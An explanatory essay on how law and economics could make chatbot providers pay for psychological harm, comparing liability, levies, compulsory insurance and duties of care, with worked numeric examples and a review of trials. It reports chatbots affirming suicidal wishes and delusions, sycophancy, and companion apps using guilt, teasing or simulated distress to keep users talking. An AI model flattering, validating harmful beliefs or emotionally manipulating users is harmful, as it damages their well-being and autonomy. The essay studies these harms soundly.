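# Making chatbot providers pay for psychological harm: liability, levies, insurance and duties of care

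## What it means to make chatbot providers bear psychological costs

A chatbot is a computer program that people talk to in ordinary language. Current chatbots run on large language models, statistical systems that developers train on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Their replies are fluent and often warm, and many people use them for company and personal advice as well as for homework or office work. Some users, and the families of some who have died, say that long conversations with a chatbot led to dependence, isolation, delusions or suicide. Lawmakers and courts now have to decide whether the provider, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, should pay for such harm. They also have to decide how, because lawsuits, industry charges, insurance requirements and safety rules take money from providers at different times and send it to different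 people.

### Chatbots and their users

A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, helps with a broad range of tasks. A companion chatbot, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, is one that its provider designs or markets for friendship, romance or role play. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's technology commission, concludes that the distinction means little for policy because people also use general assistants as companions. In a 2025 British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds about AI companions, ChatGPT was the preferred "companion", at 78%. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that only 5% of people who sought emotional support from AI used a product sold for companionship. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) calls any AI system that provides companionship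 a companion, whatever its designer intended.

The "companion" label is still somewhat informative about risk. In one study that JCOTS describes, general assistants responded appropriately to adolescents' mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion chatbots. A law that covered only companion chatbots would apply to the group that did worse in this study, but it would exclude most conversations with chatbots.

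A large part of the world's population now has those conversations. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users in late September 2026. The Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). The two counts overlap because many people use both. In the United States, the Pew Research Center found in 2026 that about half of adults used chatbots, 25% used them almost daily, and 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. In 2025, it found that 64% of teenagers used chatbots. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that more than half of people use AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

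Most users pay nothing. OpenAI said in early December that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (*ChatGPT付费用户突破1亿 OpenAI新智能体Dots扩大服务范围*, 2026). That leaves roughly eleven in twelve users on the free service, and users cannot learn of a risk from a price of zero. JCOTS adds that a provider may put engagement ahead of safety where its revenue depends on how long people keep talking.

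### The alleged harms and who pays for them

The most serious alleged harms appear to be the rarest. The table below starts with these and moves to milder, more common ones. It follows, with some regrouping, the list of emotional and relational harms that JCOTS drew from research. The last column is based on how countries ordinarily pay for illness, care and policing, though the split of costs between insurer, state and household varies from place to place.

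| Alleged harm | What happens | Who bears the cost today |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | The chatbot affirms a user's wish to die, or encourages it | The user; the family, in grief and lost income; emergency services and hospitals |
| Psychosis and delusions | The chatbot supports false beliefs until the user loses touch with the reality other people share | The user; health insurers or public health services; relatives who provide care |
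| Violence towards others | The chatbot validates aggressive thoughts, and the user acts on them | Victims; police, courts and prisons |
| Abuse and manipulation | The user meets unwanted sexual content, controlling talk, or pressure to buy things or reveal secrets | The user; parents, where the user is a child |
| Dependence | The user forms an obsessive attachment, and suffers when an update changes the chatbot's persona | The user, in time and well-being; schools and employers |
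| Loneliness and lost human contact | The user withdraws from friends and loses practice at handling disagreement | The user; friends and partners; perhaps health services later |

A suspected cause of several of these harms is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user even when this is untruthful or against the user's interests. The provider is not in the last column. It bears part of the cost only if someone sues it, a regulator fines it, customers leave, or it chooses to spend money on safeguards.

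Most of the entries in the table are only alleged. The New York Times documented more than 50 psychological crises connected with chatbots within a year, but a count of the cases it found cannot establish how often such crises occur or what caused them. JCOTS judges that a growing body of evidence links chatbot use with emotional harm, but that little of it yet establishes cause across a population.

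Whether a chatbot caused harm depends on what its effects are compared with. Knox and colleagues define harm by comparison with two alternatives, one without the AI companion and one where a more responsible designer built it. For example, a lonely man whose chatbot comforts him, but also talks him out of seeing his sister, may be better off than he would be with no chatbot and worse off than he would be with a better one. The comparison with no chatbot gives the attributable share, meaning the part of an observed harm that would not have happened without the chatbot. The comparison with a better chatbot bears on whether the provider should have built its product differently.

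### Costs to others and costs to oneself

Suppose a young man spends weeks telling a chatbot that strangers are following him, the chatbot agrees, and he becomes psychotic. His father leaves a job that pays 40,000 dollars a year to look after him. The family loses that income, and the provider bears none of the loss. Economists call the father's loss an externality, a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its price leaves out. If taxpayers fund the son's hospital bed, that cost is an externality too. Internalizing such a cost means making the party that causes it bear it, which gives that party a reason to reduce it.

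Another man talks to a companion chatbot for four hours a night, drops his evening class, and five months later wishes he had stopped after the first week. Perhaps nobody else has lost anything. His loss is an internality, meaning harm that users do to their future selves because they misjudge a product or cannot control their use of it. Knox and colleagues illustrate the conflict between immediate and longer-term wishes with the example of giving a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to quit. A designer who serves only the immediate wish makes the longer-term one harder to fulfill.

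The provider can reply that this second man agreed to the service. That argument is stronger when customers understand the risk and can leave, because a harmful product then loses customers and its maker has a commercial reason to improve it. When customers do not understand the risk or cannot leave, the provider may set its fees, design and safety budget as though the harm were smaller than it is.

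Many users cannot learn the risks. JCOTS finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing and incident reporting, so even careful customers have little information to consult. The service can also become something the user did not agree to. One six-month study in the JCOTS review observed "relational drift", in which people who came for help with tasks began having more intimate exchanges, and some became dependent or isolated.

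Other users are children, whose agreement counts for less in law because they judge such bargains poorly. The advocacy group Common Sense Media estimated in 2025 that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Knox and colleagues note that in the same year xAI released a companion character that pushed sexually explicit role play, inside an app whose iPhone version reportedly had an age rating of 12.

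Some users know the risk and still cannot stop. Features that JCOTS associates with dependence include daily login rewards, questions at the end of each reply that invite the user to continue, and simulated distress when the user says goodbye. Replika users on Reddit have described guilt and shame about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account.

Regret alone does not prove an internality. People also regret evenings spent watching television, and an adult may knowingly prefer a chatbot to the company he could realistically find elsewhere. A legislature that wants to charge providers for internalities needs evidence that users misjudged the product or lost control of their use. The father's case is simpler because he made no choice about the chatbot.

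### Diffuse harm

Both kinds of cost are hard to recover when the harm is diffuse. Harm can be diffuse because it is thinly spread or because it is hard to trace, and these are separate problems.

Psychological harm can be large in total even when each user loses little. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users loses sleep and time with other people worth 50 dollars a year. The total is 600 million dollars a year, but no single user has lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile, even if the provider's logs recorded every wasted hour exactly.

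Tracing the cause of harm can be difficult even when the harm is a death. A man who kills himself after months of conversation with a chatbot may also have had depression, a recent divorce and debts. JCOTS points out that most studies cannot completely rule out such other influences. Chatbots make this harder because their replies are unpredictable, their developers often cannot explain why they produced a particular reply, and providers change them so often that findings about a chatbot in 2022 may not hold for the same chatbot in 2024.

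Statistics may one day show how often a chatbot causes psychological harm in a population without showing whom it harmed. If research found that 10% of psychotic episodes among a chatbot's heavy users would not have occurred without it, nobody could say which patients made up that 10%. If the patients had no other evidence, a court that asked whether the chatbot more likely than not caused a given patient's episode would reject every claim, including those from patients the chatbot had harmed.

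### Four ways to make a provider pay

Under liability, a provider pays damages to the injured person or their family after the harm has happened, usually through a judgment or a settlement. Under negligence rules, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, whereas under strict liability it pays for harm it caused even if it was careful.

A levy is a compulsory charge that every provider in an industry pays regularly, whether or not anyone has traced an injury to that provider. The revenue goes into a fund for a stated purpose, such as treatment, and patients benefit without having to sue.

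Under compulsory insurance, a provider must pay premiums to an insurer in advance to be allowed to offer its chatbot. If the provider becomes liable for a harm the policy covers, the insurer pays the victim up to the policy's limit.

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, so a provider first pays for safeguards, before anyone is harmed. If it neglects them, a regulator that enforces the duty may fine it, or a court may order it to pay damages to the victim.

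Liability could replace the father's lost wages if the law recognises a relative's loss and he can prove what made his son ill. A levy could pay for the son's treatment without such proof, but it probably wouldn't replace the father's wages. A lawsuit would be nearly useless to the regretful user, who lost five months of evenings. He would gain more from a duty of care that had obliged the provider to let him leave a conversation easily, or from counselling paid for by a levy.

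Insurance is meant to deal with judgment-proof companies, which have too few assets to pay the damages they may owe and so have too little reason to avoid them. The maker of a small companion app is more likely to be judgment-proof than Google. Insurance does not increase what a provider owes. The tools can also be combined, since a provider can owe a duty of care, face lawsuits for breaching it, and carry insurance against those lawsuits. Economic theory has formal results on when each tool induces the right amount of care.

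### Benefits and net cost

Charging providers for the harms alone would overstate the net harm of chatbots, because users also benefit from them. In *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026) analysed Reddit discussions to learn why people take their troubles to a chatbot instead of a person. Users valued that the chatbot was anonymous, non-judgemental and available at any hour, and that talking to it did not burden a friend. They used it to work through distress and rehearse difficult conversations. The discussions also included accounts of dependency and of chatbots validating delusions, and the qualities users valued sometimes contributed to these harms. Reddit posts cannot show how common the benefits or harms are.

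The evidence for chatbots' benefits is about as thin as the evidence for their harms. Some of the studies in the JCOTS review found reductions in loneliness, depression and anxiety, but measured them in small samples over days or weeks. In one study of chatbots trained specifically to treat mental health conditions, symptoms had improved after two months, but the benefit was negligible by three months.

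The relevant measure for a legislature is net harm, meaning the harm that would not have happened without chatbots minus the good that would not have happened without them. A charge that ignored the good could itself cause harm. If a provider had to pay for every suicide that followed a conversation with its chatbot, and earned nothing from the free users whom such conversations had helped, its safest course would be to make the chatbot refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with people who had nobody else to tell.

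There are limits to subtracting some people's benefits from other people's harms. Relief for a million users does not help the father who left his job. Knox and colleagues decline to weigh substantial harm to some people against benefits to others, and a court does not ordinarily reduce a victim's damages because other people enjoyed the product. Net cost can help a legislature decide how strongly to discourage a product or design feature, but what a provider owes a particular family depends on that family's loss.

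## What economic theory predicts for each tool

Economists who study accidents usually judge a legal rule by whether it leads the party that creates a risk to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. In *Liability for Accidents*, Steven Shavell (2005) writes society's total cost as x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm if an accident happens. The best level of care minimizes this total.

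A hypothetical example shows how the rules differ. A provider has 10 million users, and each year one in 10,000 suffers psychological harm valued at $200,000, counting treatment, lost earnings and suffering. That makes 1,000 victims and $200 million in harm a year. For $50 million a year, the provider could hire staff to step into dangerous conversations, a safeguard that would halve the number of victims. The total cost to society would fall to $150 million, with $50 million spent on the safeguard and $100 million in remaining harm. But the provider will buy the safeguard only if doing so lowers its own bill. The table shows the provider's bill under each rule, including the cost of the safeguard, in millions of dollars a year.

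| Rule | Bill without the safeguard | Bill with the safeguard | Does the provider buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability and no levy | 0 | 50 | No |
| Strict liability, every victim recovers | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| Strict liability, one victim in ten recovers | 20 | 60 | No |
| One victim in ten recovers, damages multiplied by ten | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| Flat levy of $20 a user | 200 | 250 | No |
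| Levy of $20 a user, or $10 with the safeguard | 200 | 150 | Yes |
| Strict liability, provider has only $15 million | 15 | 65 | No |
| Provider has only $15 million, risk-rated insurance is compulsory | 200 | 150 | Yes |

### Pigou's tax and Coase's reply

The idea of a corrective tax goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who argued in 1920 that a tax can add to prices the costs to society that they leave out (Faivre and Cen, 2026, *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*). Ideally, the tax equals the harm that one more unit of the activity causes. For the invented provider, that is $200 million in harm divided by 10 million users, or $20 a user.

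Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the parties could often solve the problem by bargaining. Shavell gives the example of a factory whose smoke does $1,000 of harm, which a $100 scrubber would prevent. Even if the law lets the factory pollute, its neighbour can offer it between $100 and $1,000 to install the scrubber. If nothing prevents such deals, the factory will install the scrubber whether or not the law lets it pollute, and the law mainly affects who pays for it.

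The chatbot safeguard is worth $10 to each user on average and would cost $5 each, so the users could in principle pool their money to buy it. But 10 million strangers cannot negotiate, many do not know of the risk, and nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. Some victims may not even be users, such as a father who leaves his job to look after his son.

Users can also leave. Shavell shows that if they knew how risky each firm's product was, competition would lead firms to take proper care without any liability. An informed user would rather pay $5 for the safeguard and bear $10 of risk than bear $20 of risk. But if users knew only the average risk of all chatbots, no provider could attract customers by being safer, and none would buy the safeguard. If users underestimated the average risk, they would also use chatbots too much.

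Competition is unlikely to make providers pay for safeguards while commercial chatbots lack independent safety testing. A disclaimer in the terms of service also does not prove that users knowingly accepted the risk. In Shavell's analysis, customers who underestimate a danger see little value in a warranty against it and may choose to go without one.

### Who knows the risk

If bargaining and competition both fail, a legislature has to choose a tool. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability and regulation on four grounds: whether the authorities or private parties know more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they will be sued, and what each system costs to run. Shavell suggests using liability for the typical accident and direct regulation for significant hazards to health or the environment.

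Strict liability often has an advantage over regulation because courts need less information than regulators. Suppose a safeguard costs $50 million and would prevent $100 million of harm. A regulator has to know both figures before ordering it. Under strict liability, a court only has to measure the harm that has happened, and the provider, which knows its own costs, can work out that spending $50 million would save it $100 million in damages.

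The advantage disappears when victims do not know that anyone has harmed them. Shavell gives the example of people who breathe in an odourless carcinogen, and suggests that the state may then be a better enforcer than the victims. Someone who drifts away from friends over a year of nightly conversations with a chatbot may also not know that it has harmed them.

Under negligence, the court must decide what reasonable care required. If it correctly decides that reasonable care included the safeguard, the provider owes $200 million without the safeguard and nothing with it, so it pays the $50 million to install it. Negligence then leads to the same level of care as strict liability.

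The two rules differ over the 500 people whom the chatbot still harms. Under strict liability the provider pays them $100 million, so each user costs it $15 a year: $5 for the safeguard and $10 in damages. Under negligence these victims bear their own losses, and each user costs the provider only $5. It will therefore sell to someone who values the chatbot at $8 above its running cost, even though the safeguard and the harm together cost society $15 per user. Negligence can thus produce the right level of care and still let a dangerous activity grow too large. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) first developed this distinction between the care that people take and the scale on which they act.

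Strict liability also gives the provider a reason to take precautions that a court cannot observe. Many small choices about how a chatbot flatters or questions its users may matter as much as the provider's safety staff, and no court could write them all into a standard of care.

But a user who expects full compensation has less reason to limit his own use. Shavell's result about scale also assumes that customers pay roughly what the product is worth to them. A free user might bring in $8 of advertising revenue and gain $40 worth of companionship. A provider that had to spend $15 on him would shut him out, even though his gain exceeds the cost.

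### Victims who recover nothing

Many victims never sue, and others lose. If one in ten recovers damages under strict liability, the provider pays $20 million a year, and the safeguard would save it only $10 million. The safeguard is worth its price to the provider only if at least half of the victims recover damages. Under negligence, a quarter could be enough, because the safeguard removes the provider's whole liability instead of half of it. That assumes a negligent provider is liable to all 1,000 victims. If it is liable only for the harm that the safeguard would have prevented, the threshold rises to half.

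Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the probability of recovery. If that probability is one in ten, each successful claimant receives $2 million, the provider again faces a bill of $200 million, and it buys the safeguard. But of the 500 people who still suffer harm, 50 receive ten times their loss and 450 receive nothing. The court also has to know the probability. If it multiplied damages by ten when one victim in five recovered, the provider would pay for twice the harm it did.

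Other victims lose because they cannot prove what made them ill. Suppose that 9,000 other users have the same kind of breakdown for unrelated reasons, and nobody can tell them from the 1,000 whom the chatbot harmed. The share attributable to the chatbot is 10%, so all 10,000 claims fail the usual more-likely-than-not test, and the provider pays nothing with or without the safeguard. If the attributable share were 60%, all the claims would succeed, and the provider would also pay for breakdowns it did not cause.

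Under proportional liability, a defendant pays each claimant the harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant caused it. If a chatbot causes 1,000 of 10,000 breakdowns and each breakdown does $200,000 of harm, the provider pays each claimant $20,000, or $200 million in total. If a safeguard reduces the breakdowns the chatbot causes to 500 of 9,500, the probability falls to about 5.3% and the total to $100 million. The provider saves exactly the value of the harm the safeguard prevents, so it has the right incentive to adopt the safeguard even though no one knows which claimants the chatbot harmed.

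The calculation works only if the court uses this provider's own share. If courts applied a fixed industry average of 10%, the provider would owe $20,000 to each of 9,500 people, or $190 million, and the safeguard would save it only $10 million. Shavell notes the same weakness in market-share liability, where a court uses a firm's share of sales to estimate the probability that it caused the harm and ignores whether its product is safer than its rivals'. Proportional liability also compensates victims poorly. Each victim receives a tenth of their loss, and nine-tenths of the money goes to people the chatbot did not harm.

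Neither remedy works if the harm is spread thinly across many users. Suppose nobody suffers a breakdown, but each of the 10 million users loses $20, perhaps through a few nights of bad sleep. The total harm is still $200 million, and the safeguard would still prevent half of it, but nobody sues over $20, so there are no damages to multiply. A class action, in which one case covers many victims, could combine the claims. But if the court had to measure each person's loss separately, the case would probably cost more to run than a tax or a regulation.

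Lawsuits can be wasteful for large harms as well. Shavell cites estimates that legal and court costs equal or exceed what victims receive. If they are equal, paying $100 million to the victims who remain after the safeguard would add another $100 million in legal and court costs. The total cost to society would be $250 million, compared with $200 million with no lawsuits and no safeguard. This total leaves out the value of compensation to the families who receive it. A negligence rule may cost less overall because victims have little reason to sue a provider known to be careful, though each case costs more when the court has to judge the provider's conduct.

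### Flat and graded levies

A flat levy of $20 a user raises $200 million even if nobody sues, which is enough to pay for the victims' care. It also discourages the provider from signing up people who bring in less than $20. But the provider owes the same levy whether or not it buys the safeguard, so buying it would only add $50 million to its costs. Shavell (2010), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, proves this for any tax that depends only on the amount of an activity. In his model, people who pay such a tax take no precautions, but they do choose the right amount of the activity, given that it is more dangerous than it needs to be.

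A flat levy also charges providers the same amount per user, however much harm they do. Suppose a careful general assistant does $5 of harm per user and a reckless companion app does $35. If the two have equal numbers of users, a levy set at the average of $20 leaves the assistant with too few users and the companion app with too many.

Shavell suggests that taxes may work better than liability for pollution of the air or large bodies of water, where a unit of pollutant does much the same harm whoever releases it and victims struggle to prove its source. He expects liability to work better in most other areas, because risks vary and precautions matter. The risks of chatbots probably vary a great deal between providers, which counts against a flat levy, but victims may seldom be able to sue, which weakens the case for liability.

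With a risk-graded levy of $20 without the safeguard and $10 with it, the provider would save $100 million in levy payments by spending $50 million on the safeguard. But to set the two rates, the regulator has to know how much harm the safeguard prevents, which a court applying strict liability does not need to know. Faivre and Cen discuss a similar design, in which companies pay less tax if their systems do well on public safety benchmarks. They warn that companies may learn to pass the test without reducing the risk much.

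Their general advice is to match the tax to its purpose. A tax meant to change behavior should fall on the harmful activity or its closest measurable proxy, and on a quantity the taxpayer can reduce. A tax meant to share the gains from AI can fall on profits, and one that funds oversight can work like a user fee. By this standard, the flat levy on users is a reasonable way to fund treatment but a poor way to make chatbots safer.

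Faivre and Cen list eight harms that AI taxes might address: data centres' demand for electricity and water, lost jobs, environmental damage, misinformation, discrimination, loss of privacy, cyberattacks and catastrophic risk. They do not list psychological harm, and they mention mental health only when suggesting that a tax on data centres' water or energy could pay for a database of mental health incidents related to chatbots. Such a tax might improve the evidence, but it would not give providers a reason to make their chatbots' conversations safer.

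They also argue that some harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, may be unsuitable for taxation because a price implies that the harm is acceptable as long as someone pays for it. A levy based on the expected number of child suicides would invite the same objection, and a legislature that accepted that objection would have to impose a minimum duty of care as well.

### Taxes on harm to one's future self

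Pigou's tax covers costs to other people. In the standard economic model of addiction, smokers foresee what smoking will do to them and choose it anyway, so a government has no reason to charge them for harming themselves. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* (Gruber and Koszegi, 2000) changes one assumption by giving smokers inconsistent preferences. They plan to quit later, but when the time comes they want to smoke. The best tax then also covers the harm smokers do to themselves, which economists call internalities, and Gruber and Koszegi estimated that it should be at least a dollar a pack higher than in the standard model. In a later essay for the American health policy foundation NIHCM, Gruber put the tax needed at $5 to $10 a pack.

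Economists often model such preferences by assuming that people count future costs and benefits at a fraction, β, of their value. Suppose β is one half, and another hour with a companion chatbot tonight is worth $6 to a man but will cost him $10 over the following weeks. Tonight he counts the later cost as $5, so he keeps talking. If he had planned the evening a week earlier, he would have counted the benefit as $3 and the cost as $5, and planned to stop. The right charge is the part of the cost he ignores, (1 − β) × $10, or $5 for the hour. A charge of $10 would be too high because he already counts half the cost.

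A levy of $20 per user would give the provider no reason to discourage very long conversations, because it would owe the same for a man who talks for ten minutes a week as for one who talks for four hours a night. If the service is free, neither man would notice the levy. Charging the provider for each hour of use might work better, because it would make very long conversations less profitable.

Market power complicates the calculation. *Cigarette Taxes with Endogenous Addictiveness* models smokers who give too much weight to the present and also harm others, both of which lead to too much smoking. It also includes a monopoly producer, whose high price has the opposite effect, so the right correction could be a tax or a subsidy. This opposing effect is probably weak for a free chatbot.

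The main objection to taxing internalities is that it is paternalistic. In a reply published by the Cato Institute, a critic who also preferred not to smoke insisted that not smoking should be a free choice, not the product of a tax. In the NIHCM essay, Gruber answers the objection for cigarettes by saying that eight in ten smokers want to quit and that more than half of serious attempts fail within a week. A similar case for taxing chatbots would need comparable evidence about their users.

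### Providers that cannot pay

Suppose the invented provider still has 10 million users but is judgment-proof, with only $15 million in assets. Its victims' claims come to $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it. Either sum would bankrupt the company, so it loses $15 million in both cases and saves nothing by adding the safeguard. It doesn't want insurance either, because full cover would mean paying premiums for $200 million of claims when it would otherwise pay only $15 million.

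Compulsory insurance changes the provider's decision if the premium reflects the risk. Ignoring the insurer's expenses, a fair premium would be $200 million without the safeguard and $100 million with it, so the $50 million safeguard again saves the company $100 million. To pay for both the safeguard and the premium, the company has to raise $150 million a year, or $15 a user, from customers or investors. If it cannot, it closes. Closure is a good result if users gain less than $15 each from the chatbot, but a bad one if they gain more and the company cannot collect it.

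An insurer that cannot observe a provider's precautions has to charge the same premium whether or not the provider takes them, so insurance, like a flat levy, does not reward precautions. This creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Insurers usually limit it by leaving part of the loss with the customer. A solvent provider that had to bear at least half of every claim would still find the safeguard worth buying.

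A law requiring full cover would remove this incentive. Shavell therefore concludes that compulsory insurance may be undesirable if insurers cannot observe how much care companies take, and that forbidding liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, can sometimes lead to more care. But if companies can pay for the harm they cause, he finds no reason for governments to interfere in the insurance market, even when there is moral hazard.

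Governments have other ways to deal with judgment-proof companies. They can bar companies with too few assets from the market, though this also shuts out some whose benefits exceed their harms. They can also make a larger company liable for harm caused by a smaller one over which it has some control. For example, a large developer whose model is used in companion apps could refuse to supply an app that lacked safeguards.

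A levy can also charge a small provider that could never pay damages. An app with 1,000 users should expect to cause one user $200,000 of harm every ten years, so a levy equal to the expected harm would be $20,000 a year. The provider might be able to pay that, even if a single claim would bankrupt it.

### Charging twice for the same harm

Strict liability and a levy can each make a provider pay for all the harm it does, and if both do so at once, it pays twice. Suppose every victim recovers and the legislature also imposes the graded levy. With the safeguard, the provider pays $50 million for care, $100 million in damages and $100 million in levies. Each user costs the provider $25 but costs society $15, so the provider turns away people for whom the chatbot is worth $20. It also spends too much on safety. A second safeguard that cost $70 million and prevented $50 million of harm would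 save the provider $100 million in damages and levies, so the provider would buy it even though society would lose $20 million.

Shavell proposes applying liability in full and taxing only the harm for which the provider does not pay damages. If one victim in ten recovers damages, lawsuits cost the provider $2 a user, so the levy should be $18 a user. If the levy fell to $9 for a provider with the safeguard, the reductions in damages and levy together would save it the full $100 million.

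Compulsory insurance does not make the provider pay twice, and a duty of care need not either. If a regulator requires the safeguard and courts make the provider pay for the remaining harm, the provider pays $150 million in total, which equals the cost to society. Shavell finds in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* that using both is generally better than relying on one, because regulators know too little about risks and some injurers are never sued or cannot pay.

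Schwartzstein and Shleifer are more cautious about combining regulation with liability, because in their model both courts and regulators make mistakes. They find that letting regulation pre-empt lawsuits may be efficient when the activity's benefit to society exceeds the harm that too little care could cause. For chatbots, that would mean protecting a provider from lawsuits if it had complied with its regulatory duties. Whether this would be wise depends on how useful chatbots are and how competent the regulator is.

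In some cases a provider should pay both damages and a fine for the same injury. Courts tend to base damages for a death on lost future earnings, which produces low awards for children. Suppose $80,000 of each $200,000 harm is financial loss and the rest is suffering, and courts award only the $80,000. The safeguard then saves the provider only $40 million in damages, so the provider does not buy it. A fine of $120,000 per victim, paid to the state, would restore the incentive. Shavell favours this division because money can replace lost income but often cannot make up for grief, while the company's incentive should reflect both.

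## What controlled experiments show about chatbot harm

The invented provider in the economic examples harmed one user in 10,000, but a legislature needs a measured figure to charge a real one. Measuring the harm is hard because heavy chatbot users differ from other people before they start. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) notes that in interviews and surveys, people who seek out companion chatbots often give loneliness as a reason. Suppose 40% of a companion app's users are lonely, against 20% of everyone else. The app may have made its users lonely, or it may have attracted lonely people and had no effect on them. If 50% of its users were lonely when they signed up, it may even have helped.

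A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning treatments by chance. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so a later difference between them probably comes from the treatment. Researchers often report the difference in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people vary. A fall in loneliness of 0.10 SD would move someone from the middle of the population, where 50% of people are less lonely, to the point where about 46% are.

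### Trials that gave people a chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that answered in text, in a neutral voice or in a more engaging voice, and to conversations about personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

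Participants who used the chatbot more did worse on these measures, whatever their group. This is only a correlation, even though the trial was randomized, because participants decided how long to talk. Someone having a bad month may have talked more because of it. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika or, as a control, playing word games. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by day 21. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly positive,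 but their scores on a separate scale of social health did not show this pattern.

This trial was too small to rule out modest harm. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.45 standard deviations or larger. An effect a quarter of that size would usually go undetected, but it could matter a good deal across a billion users.

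A third trial, reported in Li's *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, divided 296 first-semester students into three groups for two weeks. One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day, another talked to a supportive chatbot called Sam, and the third wrote a short journal entry. Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, according to the University of British Columbia's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about 9%, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Talking to Sam was no better at reducing loneliness than writing in the journal.

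The comparison may have favored the human partners. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, notes that the students who texted each other had first met briefly in person, and that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. Sam did not make students lonelier than the journal did. A student who talks to a chatbot loses the benefit of human contact only if he would otherwise have talked to a person, and a trial that assigns everyone a daily task cannot show whether he would have.

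### Taking the chatbot away

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ordinary chatbot use displaces human contact. The researchers blocked 625 American ChatGPT users from more than 30 AI services, one group for 14 days and the other for one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 SD more in the 14-day group. That group also had 0.18 SD more in-person contact, while its working hours did not change significantly. Two weeks after the block ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD.

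Of these people, 84% used ChatGPT most often for productivity, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the block, some asked their family for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead. If the effect is real, a law that covered only companion chatbots would miss it, because these people were not using ChatGPT as a friend. Some of the harm would also be an externality, because the relative who is no longer asked for a recipe loses a conversation too.

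But the result is fragile. Participants knew whether they were abstaining, and they rated their own loneliness. In the 14-day group, 86% completed the final survey, compared with 74% in the other group, but Zhao and colleagues found similar effects when they adjusted for this difference. They had planned the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 SD or more, three times the effect they found. Mood and general well-being did not improve. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which may have excluded those most attached to it.

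In the trial, the benefit of abstaining was larger for people who had held an account for longer, but it did not depend on how much time they spent with the chatbot each day. A charge for each hour of use is based on the assumption that more hours mean more harm, which the trial does not support for this kind of harm.

### Design features that a provider controls

Other experiments compare two versions of a chatbot. They can measure how much harm comes from a choice the provider made, but not how much harm chatbots do overall.

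The largest of these experiments tested chatbot warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal calculations by controlled amounts to create versions ranging from cold and formal to openly eager for a relationship. Of 3,534 British adults, 2,028 talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the rest had a single conversation.

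After four weeks, people with the relationship-seeking versions were no better or worse off than people with the cold ones. The difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD, with a margin of 0.05 either way, and the difference in social health was also insignificant. But they were more attached, scoring 6 points higher on a 100-point scale for both sadness at the end of conversations and intention to seek AI companionship in future. The relationship-seeking versions also became less appealing. People rated them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth.

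Kirk and colleagues found that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while enjoying it less. Economists use a similar self-control problem to justify taxes on cigarettes. One more person developed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm, relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one, and for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional topics, as it would be in a companion app. The pattern is not a diagnosis, and the trial found no loss of health from the warmth itself. The results suggest, however, that a provider's choice of chatbot personality can create demand without a matching benefit. Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway to that level.

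Some companion apps use a more deliberate technique when a user tries to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had a language model play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye 1,200 times. In 37% of cases the app replied with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty, hinting at a secret or a selfie, or describing the character grabbing the user's wrist. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of anger or curiosity rather than enjoyment.

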